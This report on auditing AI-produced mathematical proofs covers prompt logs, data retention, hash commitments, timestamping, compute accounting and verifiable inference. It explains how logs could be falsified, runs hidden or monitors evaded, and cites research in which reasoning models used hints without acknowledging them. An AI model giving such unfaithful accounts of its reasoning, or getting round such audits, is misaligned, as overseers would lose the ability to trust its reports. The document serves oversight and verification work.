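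The weakness of this method is that it can miss text that was in the training data. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted invented sequences in the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They could not detect medium-length sequences repeated 100 times, and long ones repeated 1,000 times gave an AUC of 0.75. A mathematician may put a draft into a few dozen sessions, which is fewer repetitions than in either test. The laboratory's filters may also delete a meaningless string but keep the mathematics around it. The mathematician also needs the model's probabilities, which developers don't usually provide for an unreleased model.

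One can also try to make the model repeat the draft. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of memorized passages from GPT-2 (*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, 2021). If a model reproduced a long unpublished passage that was not in the prompt or in anything it had retrieved, that would be nearly conclusive evidence that the passage was in its training data. Failure to extract the passage would mean little, because models memorize only a small part of their training data.

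### Tests that need the laboratory's data

Training-data attribution asks a question closer to the one in these disputes: which training texts made a certain output more likely? One method uses influence functions. For a training text z and an output score f, the estimated effect of giving z slightly more weight is

−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights, ∇ for the gradient with respect to them, and H for the curvature of the training loss. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied an approximation of this to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. In the larger models, the influential texts were often related to the output by subject rather than wording. Yet the influence fell almost to zero when the researchers reversed the order of key phrases.

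This is promising for tracing an idea, but it has no established error rate for mathematical proofs. To check an estimate properly, a laboratory would have to retrain the model without the text and see whether it still found the proof. A proof also takes many steps and often many runs, and a draft could influence one early choice that leaves no trace in the final text.

Dates can be more decisive, because a draft that didn't exist until after a snapshot's training ended can't have been in its training data. The relevant date is the end of all training, including later rounds on practice problems, not just the knowledge cutoff that the company advertises. The laboratory also has to show that the run used that snapshot throughout. A single cutoff would not be enough for the Navier–Stokes run, because OpenAI changed versions during it. A cutoff also can't rule out papers that an agent reads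 during the run.

A laboratory can also search its stored data. The simplest search looks for long sequences of words that appear in both the draft and the data. It reliably finds exact copies if the data is complete, but misses arguments in which someone has renamed the variables and rewritten the sentences. A search by meaning finds more of these arguments, along with many false matches from published papers on the same subject. In Thom's case, it would presumably find his own published work with Kun.

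Outsiders have no general right to make such a search, although courts can order access to stored chats. In November 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to give The New York Times and other plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's objection that the order let litigants demand conversations "without first narrowing for relevance". A search of one mathematician's account, with that person's consent, would be much narrower. Even then, finding the chats in storage would not show that a model had been trained on them, so the searcher would also need the list of data used to train each snapshot.

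None of these methods can show that an idea was absent. A complete search can determine whether a particular passage is present, but an idea can appear in different notation, in a question that assumes the right lemma, or split between two texts. It can also pass through an earlier model. If that model learned from a chat and then wrote practice problems for its successor, a search of the successor's data might find no trace of the chat. Even a clean cutoff excludes only a particular draft, since someone else may have published a similar idea years before.

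### Zero data retention

Researchers can reduce the risk by using a service with zero data retention, where the company agrees not to store prompts or answers after processing a request. Text the company has not kept cannot enter later training, and nobody can look it up later. Switching off training gives less protection, because the company may still store the conversations for other purposes.

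The First Proof organizers relied on this protection for their second round. They asked contributors not to discuss candidate problems with any AI system that retained data. In late April 2026 the contributors tried the problems on several models under those terms, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to the AI companies. *First Proof Second Batch* explains that the tests left out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because it was not available with zero data retention. The organizers therefore kept the problems private but did not know beforehand whether that model could solve them.

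The protection covers only requests made under the agreement. It does not cover earlier chats, a co-author pasting the same draft into an ordinary account, or a talk at which someone describes the idea. If requests pass through another company, the protection also depends on what that company stores. Users have to trust the provider to keep to the agreement, since they cannot inspect its servers.

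When a company receives a legal order, it can matter whether the company has only promised not to use a text or does not have the text at all. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers who used its models with zero data retention.

The same absence of stored text can make a later dispute harder to resolve. A researcher who suspects a leak will have no company copy of the text to search, and the company will have no transcript showing what the researcher shared. Researchers who choose zero data retention therefore need to keep their own dated copies of every prompt and answer.

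## Prompt logs and transcripts: what a complete record contains

Outsiders depend on a laboratory's log to learn what its staff told a model. The day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Peter Woit of Columbia University called on mathematicians to demand such records. In *A Modest Proposal* (Woit, 2026), he borrows the rule from experimental science, where a paper has to describe the experiment as well as the result. He wants to know which agents and training data OpenAI used, and what prompts it gave the agents and when. Other mathematicians could then adopt the methods, and the answers would help settle priority. Journals could also treat a result differently if it came from a prompt that just said "solve problem X".

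Some of Woit's readers objected. One commented that nobody asks human mathematicians to make their inspiration repeatable, and that a machine-checked proof is already more reproducible than most mathematics. Another asked why people should demand more of a language model than of each other. These are good reasons not to make a log a condition for accepting a theorem. They are weaker when a company says its model worked alone, because that is a factual claim about a product, and the proof doesn't support it. A model's work is also easier to record than a person's. Nobody can write down everything a mathematician thought over three years, but the software that runs the agents already handles every message and can save them all.

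### The fields of a log

| Field | What it contains | Assertion it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Human inputs | Exact text, author, time and recipients | No person steered the model |
| System prompts | Standing instructions that the model receives before its task | No person steered the model |
| Harness code | The version that ran, with its rules for dividing work, ranking drafts and stopping | No person steered the model; the laboratory did not pick the result from many failures |
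| Snapshot identifier | A fingerprint of the weights, and the time of any change of version | The model did not learn from a particular draft in training |
| Sampling settings | Degree of randomness, length limits, number of parallel runs | The laboratory did not pick the result from many failures |
| Tool calls and pages read | Every query, and a copy of the text it returned | The model did not draw on other people's unpublished work |
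| Messages between agents | Text, sender, recipient and time | The work began and ended when stated; the idea arose during the run |
| Failed and abandoned runs | Problem, dates, cost and reason for stopping | The laboratory did not pick the result from many failures |
| Human edits | The raw output and each later version, with the editor's name | No person supplied or repaired part of the argument |

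A summary of human inputs is a poor substitute for the exact words. "Staff encouraged the model to continue" could describe a message that read "keep going" or one that read "keep going with the second idea", but only the second message contains a mathematical judgement. The list of recipients also matters, because a message sent to every group of agents has more influence than one sent to one group in fifty.

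Some human inputs reach a model through another model. In the Navier–Stokes run, staff used Codex to write follow-up prompts. A log that listed only Codex as the author would hide the human input, so each prompt needs a link to the request a person typed into Codex and any material they attached.

A system prompt can contain advice that somebody wrote long before the run. "If a direct proof fails, look for a counterexample" would suit thousands of problems, and most people would accept it as part of the tool. A sentence in the same file about which groups might refute Connes's conjecture would be a hint. Harness code raises a similar issue because it can include rules for choosing between drafts. If someone changes a rule during a run, the log should list that change among the human inputs.

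A model's name does not identify which snapshot was used. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September. Because staff changed versions even during the Navier–Stokes run, these results may come from several snapshots with different training data.

Sampling settings control how much chance enters a run. The model gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the software typically picks token i with probability

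pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. If one token scores 2 points more than another, the software picks it about 7 times as often at T = 1 and about 55 times as often at T = 0.5. A higher temperature therefore makes the attempts more varied. That helps a laboratory that can afford many attempts and has a checker to reject the bad ones, so readers need the temperature and the number of attempts together.

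The log should keep a copy of every page an agent read, because web pages change. Together with the agents' messages, these copies can show where an idea first appeared. If the key lemma first occurs in an agent's message, and no earlier prompt or retrieved page contains it, a direct hint from staff is very unlikely, although the model may still have learned the lemma in training.

An entry for a failed run needs to include the reason it ended. A run that used its whole budget is better evidence that the model couldn't solve the problem than one that someone cancelled after an hour to free the machines. Readers also need to compare successes with failures on problems of similar difficulty. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a panel of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, asks any laboratory that releases many results at once to explain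 how it chose the problems and report how many of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve (*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, 2026).

Even a complete log covers only what passed through the computers. If an employee hears a rumour and picks one version of a problem because of it, the log will contain the choice but not the rumour.

### Finding a hint among 2.7 million messages

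An outsider who received a full log of the Navier–Stokes work would face 2.7 million messages. Suppose that 27 of them carried hints from people and nothing marked them as human. If the outsider read n messages chosen at random, the probability of missing all 27 would be about

(1 − n/2,700,000)²⁷.

For a 95% chance of catching at least one, this has to equal 0.05, which gives

n = 2,700,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/27)) ≈ 284,000.

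One person spending ten seconds on each message would need about 20 working weeks, and ten seconds is seldom enough to follow research mathematics. The task grows quickly when there are fewer hints.

| Hints among 2.7 million messages | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 270 | 30,000 |
| 27 | 284,000 |
| 3 | 1.7 million |
| 1 | 2.6 million |

Finding one hint is also much easier than finding the one that mattered. A sample of 284,000 messages would contain about three of the 27 hints on average, and these might all be trivial. The sample has only a 10.5% chance of including any particular hint.

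A language model could read all the messages and flag the suspicious ones. If it wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, people would have about 2,700 false alarms to review, which is feasible. But a good hint can be very short, and "try the other case" looks the same whether a person or an agent wrote it.

A separate, complete list of human inputs avoids the need to search the log for them. The software should label each message's origin on arrival, for example by the login that sent it, because staff who compile the list afterwards may leave out messages they thought unimportant. Random sampling can still test the labels. An inspector who traces 3,000 random messages marked as machine-written and finds no error can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in a thousand of all machine-written labels is wrong. This would rule out widespread mislabelling, but among 2.7 million messages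 it would still allow for more than 2,000 wrong labels.

### What laboratories have released

No major release listed here came with a complete log. The table covers 2026 and leaves out the proofs themselves.

| Release | Record of the process | Failures reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, First Proof (February) | Sample prompts, written later to imitate what staff had typed | Attempts at all ten problems, without the number of tries |
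| Google DeepMind, First Proof (February) | Raw prompts and outputs, and the checking prompt | No answer to four of the ten problems |
| OpenAI, ten results (August) | A model-written walkthrough for each result | None counted |
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes (September) | The company's own summary of the run | None described for the other Millennium problems |
| OpenAI, 722 manuscripts (October) | Prompts and summaries for ten results | About 4,000 problems tried |
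| Alpöge with Claude, Riemann hypothesis (November) | Alpöge's account of how he directed the search | No count known |

DeepMind's First Proof files come closest to a log, because readers can inspect what staff typed and what the agents returned. OpenAI published its attempts at every problem in the same test, so readers didn't have to guess whether it had left any out. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI had been confident about one of these proofs but later accepted that it was wrong. DeepMind has also said how many problems it tried in its larger Erdős projects.

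Anthropic's disclosures vary. Willison notes that for a project in which Claude found cryptographic weaknesses, the company disclosed the cost of the tokens, $100,000, and some of the prompts. One included the line "we are not looking for low hanging fruit", which encouraged the model to seek harder results but contained no cryptography. An anonymous commenter on Woit's post complains that Alpöge released no prompts, transcripts or other records of his earlier research with Claude, naming results on Hadamard matrices, the ranks of elliptic curves and the Jacobian conjecture. This is one reader's complaint, but both sides of the Navier–Stokes dispute face the same question about their records.

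OpenAI called its ten August results "a selection". Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but he gave no number, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. theHigherGeometer quotes a mathematics blog repeating a rumour, "word on the math streets of SF", that OpenAI had tried around 500 problems, which would mean a success rate of 2%. That figure has no named source, so it deserves little weight.

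The cost of the August results is also unclear. Willison understood OpenAI to have spent up to $2,000 on each. In the announcement, OpenAI put "the total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems" at roughly $2,000, which reads more like a total for all ten. OpenAI revised other wording in the announcement after complaints, so this sentence may originally have been different. Listing the token count for each run would take ten lines and remove this tenfold uncertainty.

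### The October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, or families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing power used, and statistics on the number of problems tried. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, cites the company's repository for the figure of about 4,000 problems tried, and reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, as OpenAI told Scientific American.

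The count of problems is an improvement on August, and implies that the model produced a result for about 9% of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, add that OpenAI claims full solutions for only 63% of the 372 results, with special cases solved in another 27%. On that count, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. They contrast the 9% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Without both lists of problems, readers can't tell whether the later set was harder or the company had chosen the earlier one more favourably.

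The average successful result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. If each failed attempt used as much, OpenAI used about 3 × 4,000/372 ≈ 32 hours of computing for each result it published. That is still cheap. Leech and colleagues put a typical result very roughly at between $100 and $1,000, and they conclude that OpenAI can't have used anything like the 10,000 agents of the Navier–Stokes run.

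"A single prompt" is a stronger claim than "limited human supervision" because it rules out a long conversation between a mathematician and the model. It doesn't specify what the prompt contained or how many times staff ran it. Counterexamples make up 78 of the 372 results, so it matters whether staff prompted the model to disprove those statements or let it decide. A prompt can also include other theorems. Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers is whether any algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have a solution in fractions. The proof in the release's paper on this problem depends on two other new results in the release. Four papers cite the release's new result on the zeros of the zeta function. The full inputs would show whether somebody gave the model those results, or whether it found or proved them itself and someone connected the papers later.

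OpenAI has published few of those inputs. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs, the same ten that have summaries. The announcement mentions the summaries but not the prompts, and it does not explain how the company picked the ten. Even a random ten would leave considerable doubt, because if a tenth of the 372 results had a mathematical hint in the prompt, the sample would miss all of them about 35% of the time.

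If OpenAI's description is accurate, it could easily release the rest. One prompt for each of 4,000 problems would fit in a small file. If staff used one template throughout, the file would need only the template and the problem statements. A reader could search it for hints in an afternoon, which nobody could do with the log of the Navier–Stokes run.

OpenAI identified two results that did not follow the standard procedure. One is a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of spaces (CM abelian varieties). The other is the zeta result, which excludes zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues take the exception to mean that the zeta result used far more than three hours of computing. Constantin reports that a person also edited the 199-page zeta paper for readability. Readers with both the original and edited versions could check whether the editor changed only the prose.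 AGMAI encourages laboratories to publish unedited outputs.

OpenAI keeps a better record of what happened to the papers after release. It has promised to keep every earlier version public. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. More repairs seem likely, because the repository carries a warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*). A useful history would also record whether a person or the model found each error and which of them fixed it.

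Fuller records might also help people understand the mathematics. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He thought the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". A record of the approaches abandoned during the run might have shown him why the proof took the form it did.

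First Proof sets a stricter rule for its public track, where anyone can submit a proof made with AI. Entrants must include the complete transcript of their exchanges with the model and a record of the cost or the number of tokens, according to *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof*. This is more than OpenAI disclosed for most of its October results.

### Why a walkthrough is not a log

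The documents that OpenAI released with its August proofs look a little like transcripts, and the company calls each one "a model's narration of its thinking process". Willison describes them more exactly, saying that a model used unpublished reasoning traces to reconstruct how the proof came together. A reasoning trace is the text that a model writes for itself while it works on a problem. Leech and colleagues similarly complain that in October OpenAI used the term "reasoning traces" for compressed summaries.

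An accurate walkthrough can still leave out what a sceptic needs. Leech and colleagues estimate that each October result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. A 5,000-token summary would be 200 to 4,000 times shorter, so its writer has to omit nearly everything. A writer who wants to explain a proof will naturally keep the steps that led to it and omit the dead ends, and may also omit the point at which a new prompt arrived. A model given only the successful run cannot include the number of failed runs in its summary.

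The reasoning trace is better evidence because the model wrote it during the run, but it is still an incomplete account of the computation that produced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39% of the time.

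Those models are old, and choosing an answer from a list is much simpler than writing a proof. A long proof also forces a model to put more of its work into text. But the experiment resembles these disputes, where the question is whether someone gave the model a hint. It shows that a model can use a hint and write pages of reasoning that never mention it. Even an accurate summary of that reasoning would omit the hint.

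A log avoids this problem for human inputs because the harness records them regardless of what the model writes about them. Any hint in a prompt will therefore be in the log. It is harder to determine whether the model used the hint, and neither a walkthrough nor a raw trace can reliably show this.

### Reasons for keeping logs private

OpenAI's August and October announcements do not explain why it withheld the full transcripts. When it introduced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, the company cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding reasoning traces. It also wanted to monitor the traces for bad behaviour, which it thought would work only if it did not train the model to make them presentable, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered text. Neither concern is a reason to withhold the prompts that staff typed.

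**Rivals could train on the logs.** A company can improve its model by training it on the reasoning of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. This is a serious objection to publishing everything. Leech and colleagues estimate that the traces behind the 372 October results would total between 0.4 and 7 billion tokens. Much of that would be successful research mathematics, which is valuable training data. Human inputs, dates, model versions and failure counts would be of little use for distillation, so a laboratory could publish those and let an inspector read the traces on the laboratory's machines without taking copies.

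An agent's tool calls may include security details such as passwords, internal addresses or the layout of the system that confines it. Redaction works well for these, since a password has no bearing on who thought of a lemma. Each deletion should leave a marker with the length of the missing text, the reason for removing it and the time of the original message. Otherwise a laboratory could remove a hint and call it a security measure. An inspector who sees the originals can confirm that the markers are accurate. Confidential inspection suits harness code better than redaction, because the rule for choosing drafts may be both sensitive and relevant.

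Logs can contain personal information, and staff may not want the public to connect them with every message they typed. A consistent label, such as "employee 3", protects them and still lets readers follow one person's influence through a run. The label should come with the person's field, because a suggestion from a specialist in fluid dynamics is more likely to contain a useful idea than one from a software engineer. If an agent retrieved somebody's unpublished draft, the laboratory should not print the draft without its author's consent, but it should keep the log entry, since the author may want to know about the retrieval.

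Logs reveal research methods and unfinished work. A failed run may contain a promising approach that the laboratory plans to try again, and a good harness may have taken months to build. Redaction often fails because the secret and the evidence are the same text. Woit wants the methods published so that others can use them, which partly conflicts with the laboratory's interest in keeping them secret. A delay would resolve part of this conflict if the laboratory gave the record to an inspector at once and to the public after a year. Totals reveal much less. OpenAI could disclose that it had tried about 4,000 problems without telling competitors how to solve any of them.

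Another commenter on Woit's post suspects a simpler motive, that OpenAI wants its model to look powerful and so avoids admitting that people guided it, even though mathematicians would regard a joint proof of a famous conjecture as a spectacular success. This is speculation, and an honest company would also withhold much of a log for the reasons above. But those reasons apply much less to the list of human inputs, which readers would need to check whether the suspicion is right.

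## Timestamps and protection against later changes

A laboratory that keeps its own log can also edit it. Outsiders who first receive the file after a dispute begins can't tell whether someone has deleted a prompt, changed a date or added a failed run. The laboratory can rule out later changes with very little effort by publishing a short fingerprint of the log during the work. It is much harder to show that the log was complete and truthful in the first place.

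### Sealed claims

Scientists have long wanted to prove that they had a result without revealing it yet. In 1610 Galileo sent other astronomers a scrambled Latin sentence describing what he had seen at Saturn. Kepler read it as a sentence about two moons of Mars. Anagrams are weak evidence because the same letters can fit more than one claim.

The Academy of Sciences in Paris has accepted sealed envelopes since the eighteenth century. In 1940 the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin, then a soldier, sent it a manuscript on random processes. The academy opened the envelope in 2000, and mathematicians found that he had anticipated work others did years later. An envelope preserves the exact text, but everyone has to trust the academy to keep it closed.

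As Scientific American reported, the First Proof organizers uploaded their encrypted solutions when they set the problems, so they couldn't rewrite the solutions after seeing the entries.

A hash commitment needs only a fingerprint of the file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 32 bytes, and nobody is known to have found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. To commit to a record R, a laboratory takes three steps:

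1. It picks a random string s, called a salt.
2. It publishes c = H(s ‖ R), where H is the hash function and ‖ means that one string follows the other.
3. Later it reveals s and R, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with c.

The salt prevents guessing. If R were just "the conjecture is false", a competitor could hash that sentence and a few alternatives until one matched. With 32 random bytes in front, this search is infeasible.

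### Dating a fingerprint

A hash doesn't show when it was made, so a third party has to supply the date. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out a standard procedure for this. The requester sends only the hash to a timestamping authority. The authority checks that the hash has the right length for its type, adds the time and a serial number, and signs the result. The requester then checks the signature and confirms that the authority signed the right hash. Anyone who later receives the record can repeat these checks.

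The signed token shows that the record existed before the stated time. It doesn't show whose record it was, because the standard forbids the authority from naming the requester. A laboratory should therefore sign its record before hashing it. The token can also include the accuracy of its time. If an authority's clock is accurate to within one second, two of its tokens may need to be more than two seconds apart before anyone can tell which came first.

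Someone who controlled a timestamping authority's signing key could backdate a token, so a careful laboratory would use two unrelated authorities. DeepMind's email to the First Proof organizers before the deadline served as an informal timestamp.

A timestamp cannot rule out changes made before it. If OpenAI hashed its September log in December, the hash would show only that nobody had changed the log since December.

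### One fingerprint for 2.7 million messages

With a single hash of the whole log, a laboratory would have to reveal every message to prove that one of them belonged to it. A Merkle tree removes this problem by hashing the messages in pairs. In a log of four messages, d₀ to d₃, the software first hashes each message:

a = H(0 ‖ d₀), b = H(0 ‖ d₁), c = H(0 ‖ d₂), d = H(0 ‖ d₃).

It then combines the hashes in two rounds:

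g = H(1 ‖ a ‖ b), h = H(1 ‖ c ‖ d), and finally k = H(1 ‖ g ‖ h).

The laboratory publishes only the last hash, k, which is the root. To prove that the message d₂ is in the log, it reveals d₂ and the hashes d and g. A reader computes c from d₂, then h from c and d, then k from g and h, and compares the result with the published root. The 0 and 1 at the front of the hash inputs prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a message.

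Each extra level doubles the number of messages the tree can hold. Twenty-one levels hold 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, and 22 levels hold about 4.2 million, so the 2.7 million messages in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work would need 22 levels. The root would still be 32 bytes long, and a proof that a given message belonged to the record would take at most 22 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 704 bytes.

A laboratory could use this to publish its human inputs and keep the rest private. If staff had typed 500 prompts, the proofs for all of them would take at most 352 kilobytes. Each message needs its own salt, because a proof reveals the hash of the neighbouring message. Without the salt, a competitor could easily guess a message such as "keep going" and check the guess against the hash.

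### Public logs

If the laboratory publishes a root only at the end of the run, it can still rewrite the early messages on the last day. Publishing a root every hour for 88 hours would take less than three kilobytes and would fix the time of each message to within an hour. Readers would also need proof that each new root extends the previous one without changing it.

Certificate Transparency already keeps timestamped public logs of the certificates that browsers rely on to tell a real website from an impostor. The logs help people notice when an authority has issued a certificate wrongly. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) explains that a log returns a signed timestamp when it accepts a certificate and then adds the certificate to a Merkle tree. Anyone can ask for proof that the certificate is in the tree.

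Anyone can also ask for a consistency proof between two roots. Suppose a log with the four entries above gains three more. Its new root is H(1 ‖ k ‖ l), where l is the combined hash of the new entries. The log operator sends l, and a reader who saved the old root k combines it with l and compares the result with the new root. The comparison would fail if somebody had altered one of the first four entries. For 2.7 million entries, such a proof needs at most 23 hashes. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof.

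The operator could still show one version of the log to the public and another to a referee. Laurie and colleagues therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. Readers don't have to trust the operator as much if they compare the roots they have received, or if outside organizations countersign each root. *Notarized Agents* (2026) suggests sending every entry to several independent logs, so that a dishonest operator can't hide an entry unless all the others help.

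Website certificates are public anyway, but conversations with a model may be private, so *VCT* (2026), which describes a system for verifiable transcripts, considers a fully public log impractical. A laboratory can avoid this problem by posting only the roots.

### Showing when a run took place

A timestamp gives the latest time someone could have finished a record. To set an earliest time, the laboratory can include an unpredictable public random value in the record. Services called random beacons publish such values on a fixed schedule, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has long run one that issues a value every minute. If a file contains the value from 9:00 and an authority timestamps the file's hash at 9:10, then someone finished the file in those ten minutes.

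However, that person could have written the rest of the file a month earlier and pasted in the value at 9:05. The value has to influence the run itself. The software computes a model's random choices from a starting number called a seed. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, study a common method that picks the token i with the largest value of

zᵢ + T·gᵢ(seed),

where zᵢ is the model's score for the token, T is the temperature, and gᵢ is a random number computed from the seed. If the laboratory uses the 9:00 beacon value as its seed, a transcript written before 9:00 will almost certainly not match. Someone with access to the snapshot can check this by repeating the calculation.

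The laboratory has to commit beforehand to which beacon value it will use. A beacon that publishes a value every minute provides 1,440 seeds a day, so a laboratory that could choose afterwards could make 1,440 attempts and report the successful one as its only try. The check also can't show that this was the first run to succeed. The model might have found the proof a week earlier with another seed, and staff might then have put the main idea into the new prompt, though the log would at least include that prompt.

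### What a sealed record can leave out

A timestamp can prove that a record existed by a certain date, but not that there were no earlier records. A timestamp token from 1 September on OpenAI's first Navier–Stokes prompt would have proved that the prompt existed before Buckmaster's email of 3 September, but not that there was no earlier prompt.

A laboratory can also timestamp several versions and later reveal only the one that suits it. To appear to have predicted the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, it could timestamp a salted hash of each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists of answers, then reveal the correct one. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) discusses the same trick for proofs about a model's computation and proposes a registration service that accepts only one record for each task and does not count a retry as a new task. For a mathematics run, the laboratory could register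 the problem and the run number before it sends the first prompt.

A hash cannot show that a record was accurate when it was made. If an employee types a hint and labels it as a message from an agent, the Merkle tree will preserve the wrong label.

Missing entries are the hardest problem. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) allows three verdicts on a claim that every action of an agent followed a policy. One authenticated violation contradicts the claim. Supporting it requires evidence that the records cover every action and that each action complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, even if nobody has altered the existing records. By this standard, one logged hint would refute the claim that no person steered a model. A log without any hints would support the claim only if other evidence showed that the log was complete.

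Entries can also disappear by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which a log silently lost 9.66% of its entries when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. A better design could avoid these losses, but they are a serious concern for a system with thousands of agents. A hash made after the loss would match the surviving entries, so it would not reveal that any were missing.

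### Evidence that researchers don't write

In Zhao and colleagues' main example, a firm wants to show that a person approved every email its agent sent outside the firm. The agent's own log isn't enough, so the auditor compares it with the mail gateway's list, since every email has to pass through the gateway. A laboratory has a similar gateway in its serving system, the software that sends each request to the chips running the model and returns the answer. If a separate team controls that system's log, the researchers can't hide a run just by leaving it out of their own records.

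*HANSARD* (2026) proposes recorders at five such points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegated tasks. Each recorder numbers its entries in order, so deleting entry 4,017 would leave a visible jump from 4,016 to 4,018. The numbering reveals deletions only in channels that have a recorder, so a researcher who ran a second copy of the weights on other machines would leave no gap.

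Computing records could reveal a second copy if it did enough work. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how inspectors could add up the computing an operator has declared and verified, then compare the total with what its chips could have done. The comparison is imprecise, partly because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In the paper's example, a training run declared as 10²⁵ operations took 1.5 × 10²⁵.

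Even a much smaller error would leave room for hidden runs. If inspectors could account for all but 5% of the roughly 300 billion tokens in OpenAI's September effort, 15 billion would remain unexplained, enough for 750 to 15,000 runs of the length Leech and colleagues estimated for the October results. A laboratory also uses its chips for much more than mathematics, so the real margin would be larger. Inspectors could use computing records to detect a hidden effort with 10,000 agents, but not a single extra run in which somebody tested a hint.

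Inspectors would also have to verify the token counts. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes CoIn, a method that uses a hash tree to count the tokens that a provider bills for but does not show. It also looks for fabricated reasoning, with detection rates of up to 94.7%. Like most methods of this kind, CoIn needs the provider's cooperation.

Electrical measurements depend less on the operator. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one graphics chip and recorded the current during declared work. The monitor then detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use of the model, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Such monitoring could help confirm that staff did not secretly train a model further during a run. It would probably not reveal an extra attempt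 at a proof, because that would look much like the declared work.

The experiment also used a very small model, with 168 million parameters. The method depends on an honest recording at the start. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss the best-hidden training run completely. The monitor also raised no alarms on declared work, so the inspector would have had no warning that something was wrong.

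Hardware attestation would provide more detail. A chip uses a key installed by its manufacturer to sign a statement about the software it is running. A laboratory could encrypt a model's weights so that only servers with approved logging software could use them, which would make it much harder to run the model without logging. Keeping an append-only log in the protected part of a machine need not be slow. *Right to History* cites a system of replicated servers in which such a log added only about 4% overhead.

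Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that attestation moves trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware and works only on certain graphics chips. The first objection is less serious when the chip maker has no stake in the theorem than when a laboratory designs its own chips, because the laboratory would then be vouching for itself.

### Checking that the model wrote the text

A complete log could still contain text that the model never wrote, such as a lemma that a mathematician wrote and entered as an agent's output. To rule this out, someone has to check that the stated snapshot produced the recorded answer from the recorded prompt.

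Outsiders can't repeat the calculation for an unreleased model, but a laboratory could give them a cryptographic proof that it was done correctly. The laboratory would first publish a commitment to the weights, which fixes the model without revealing it. Proving the whole calculation is slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. Newer systems save time by proving only randomly chosen parts of the calculation.

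Lim and Yong's system divides the calculation into chunks and commits to the values passed from one chunk to the next. It then proves the first and last chunks and a few others chosen at random. In their test on a 70-billion-parameter model, it proved three random chunks out of 161. Song's system also uses sampling and is designed to keep the weights and hidden prompts secret.

| System | Model size | Time to make a proof | Time to check a proof | Main source of error |
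|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and Yong | 70 billion parameters | 21 minutes | 46 seconds | A single false chunk has a 1.9% chance of inspection |
| Song | 0.6 billion parameters | 7.5 minutes | 10 milliseconds | The default settings allow almost half of the tokens to break the sampling rule |

These error rates may be acceptable for a customer who suspects that a company is using a cheaper model for all its answers, because such cheating affects most of the calculation and repeated checks would soon expose it. The rates are far too high for an autonomy claim, where one inserted sentence could matter. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output from what the system protects against. Lowering the limit from a half to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work, and a tenth of a long transcript is still more than enough to contain a lemma.

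Rounding causes another difficulty. *Sable* (2026) points out that a model's calculations vary slightly with how the server groups its requests, and that one changed token changes everything after it. Lim and Yong avoid this by proving the calculations of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In their evaluation, this version agreed with the ordinary one on the most likely next token about 85% of the time. If agreement on each token were independent, the two would agree on 100 tokens in a row about once in eleven million tries. The laboratory would therefore have to use the whole-number version to produce the mathematics itself.

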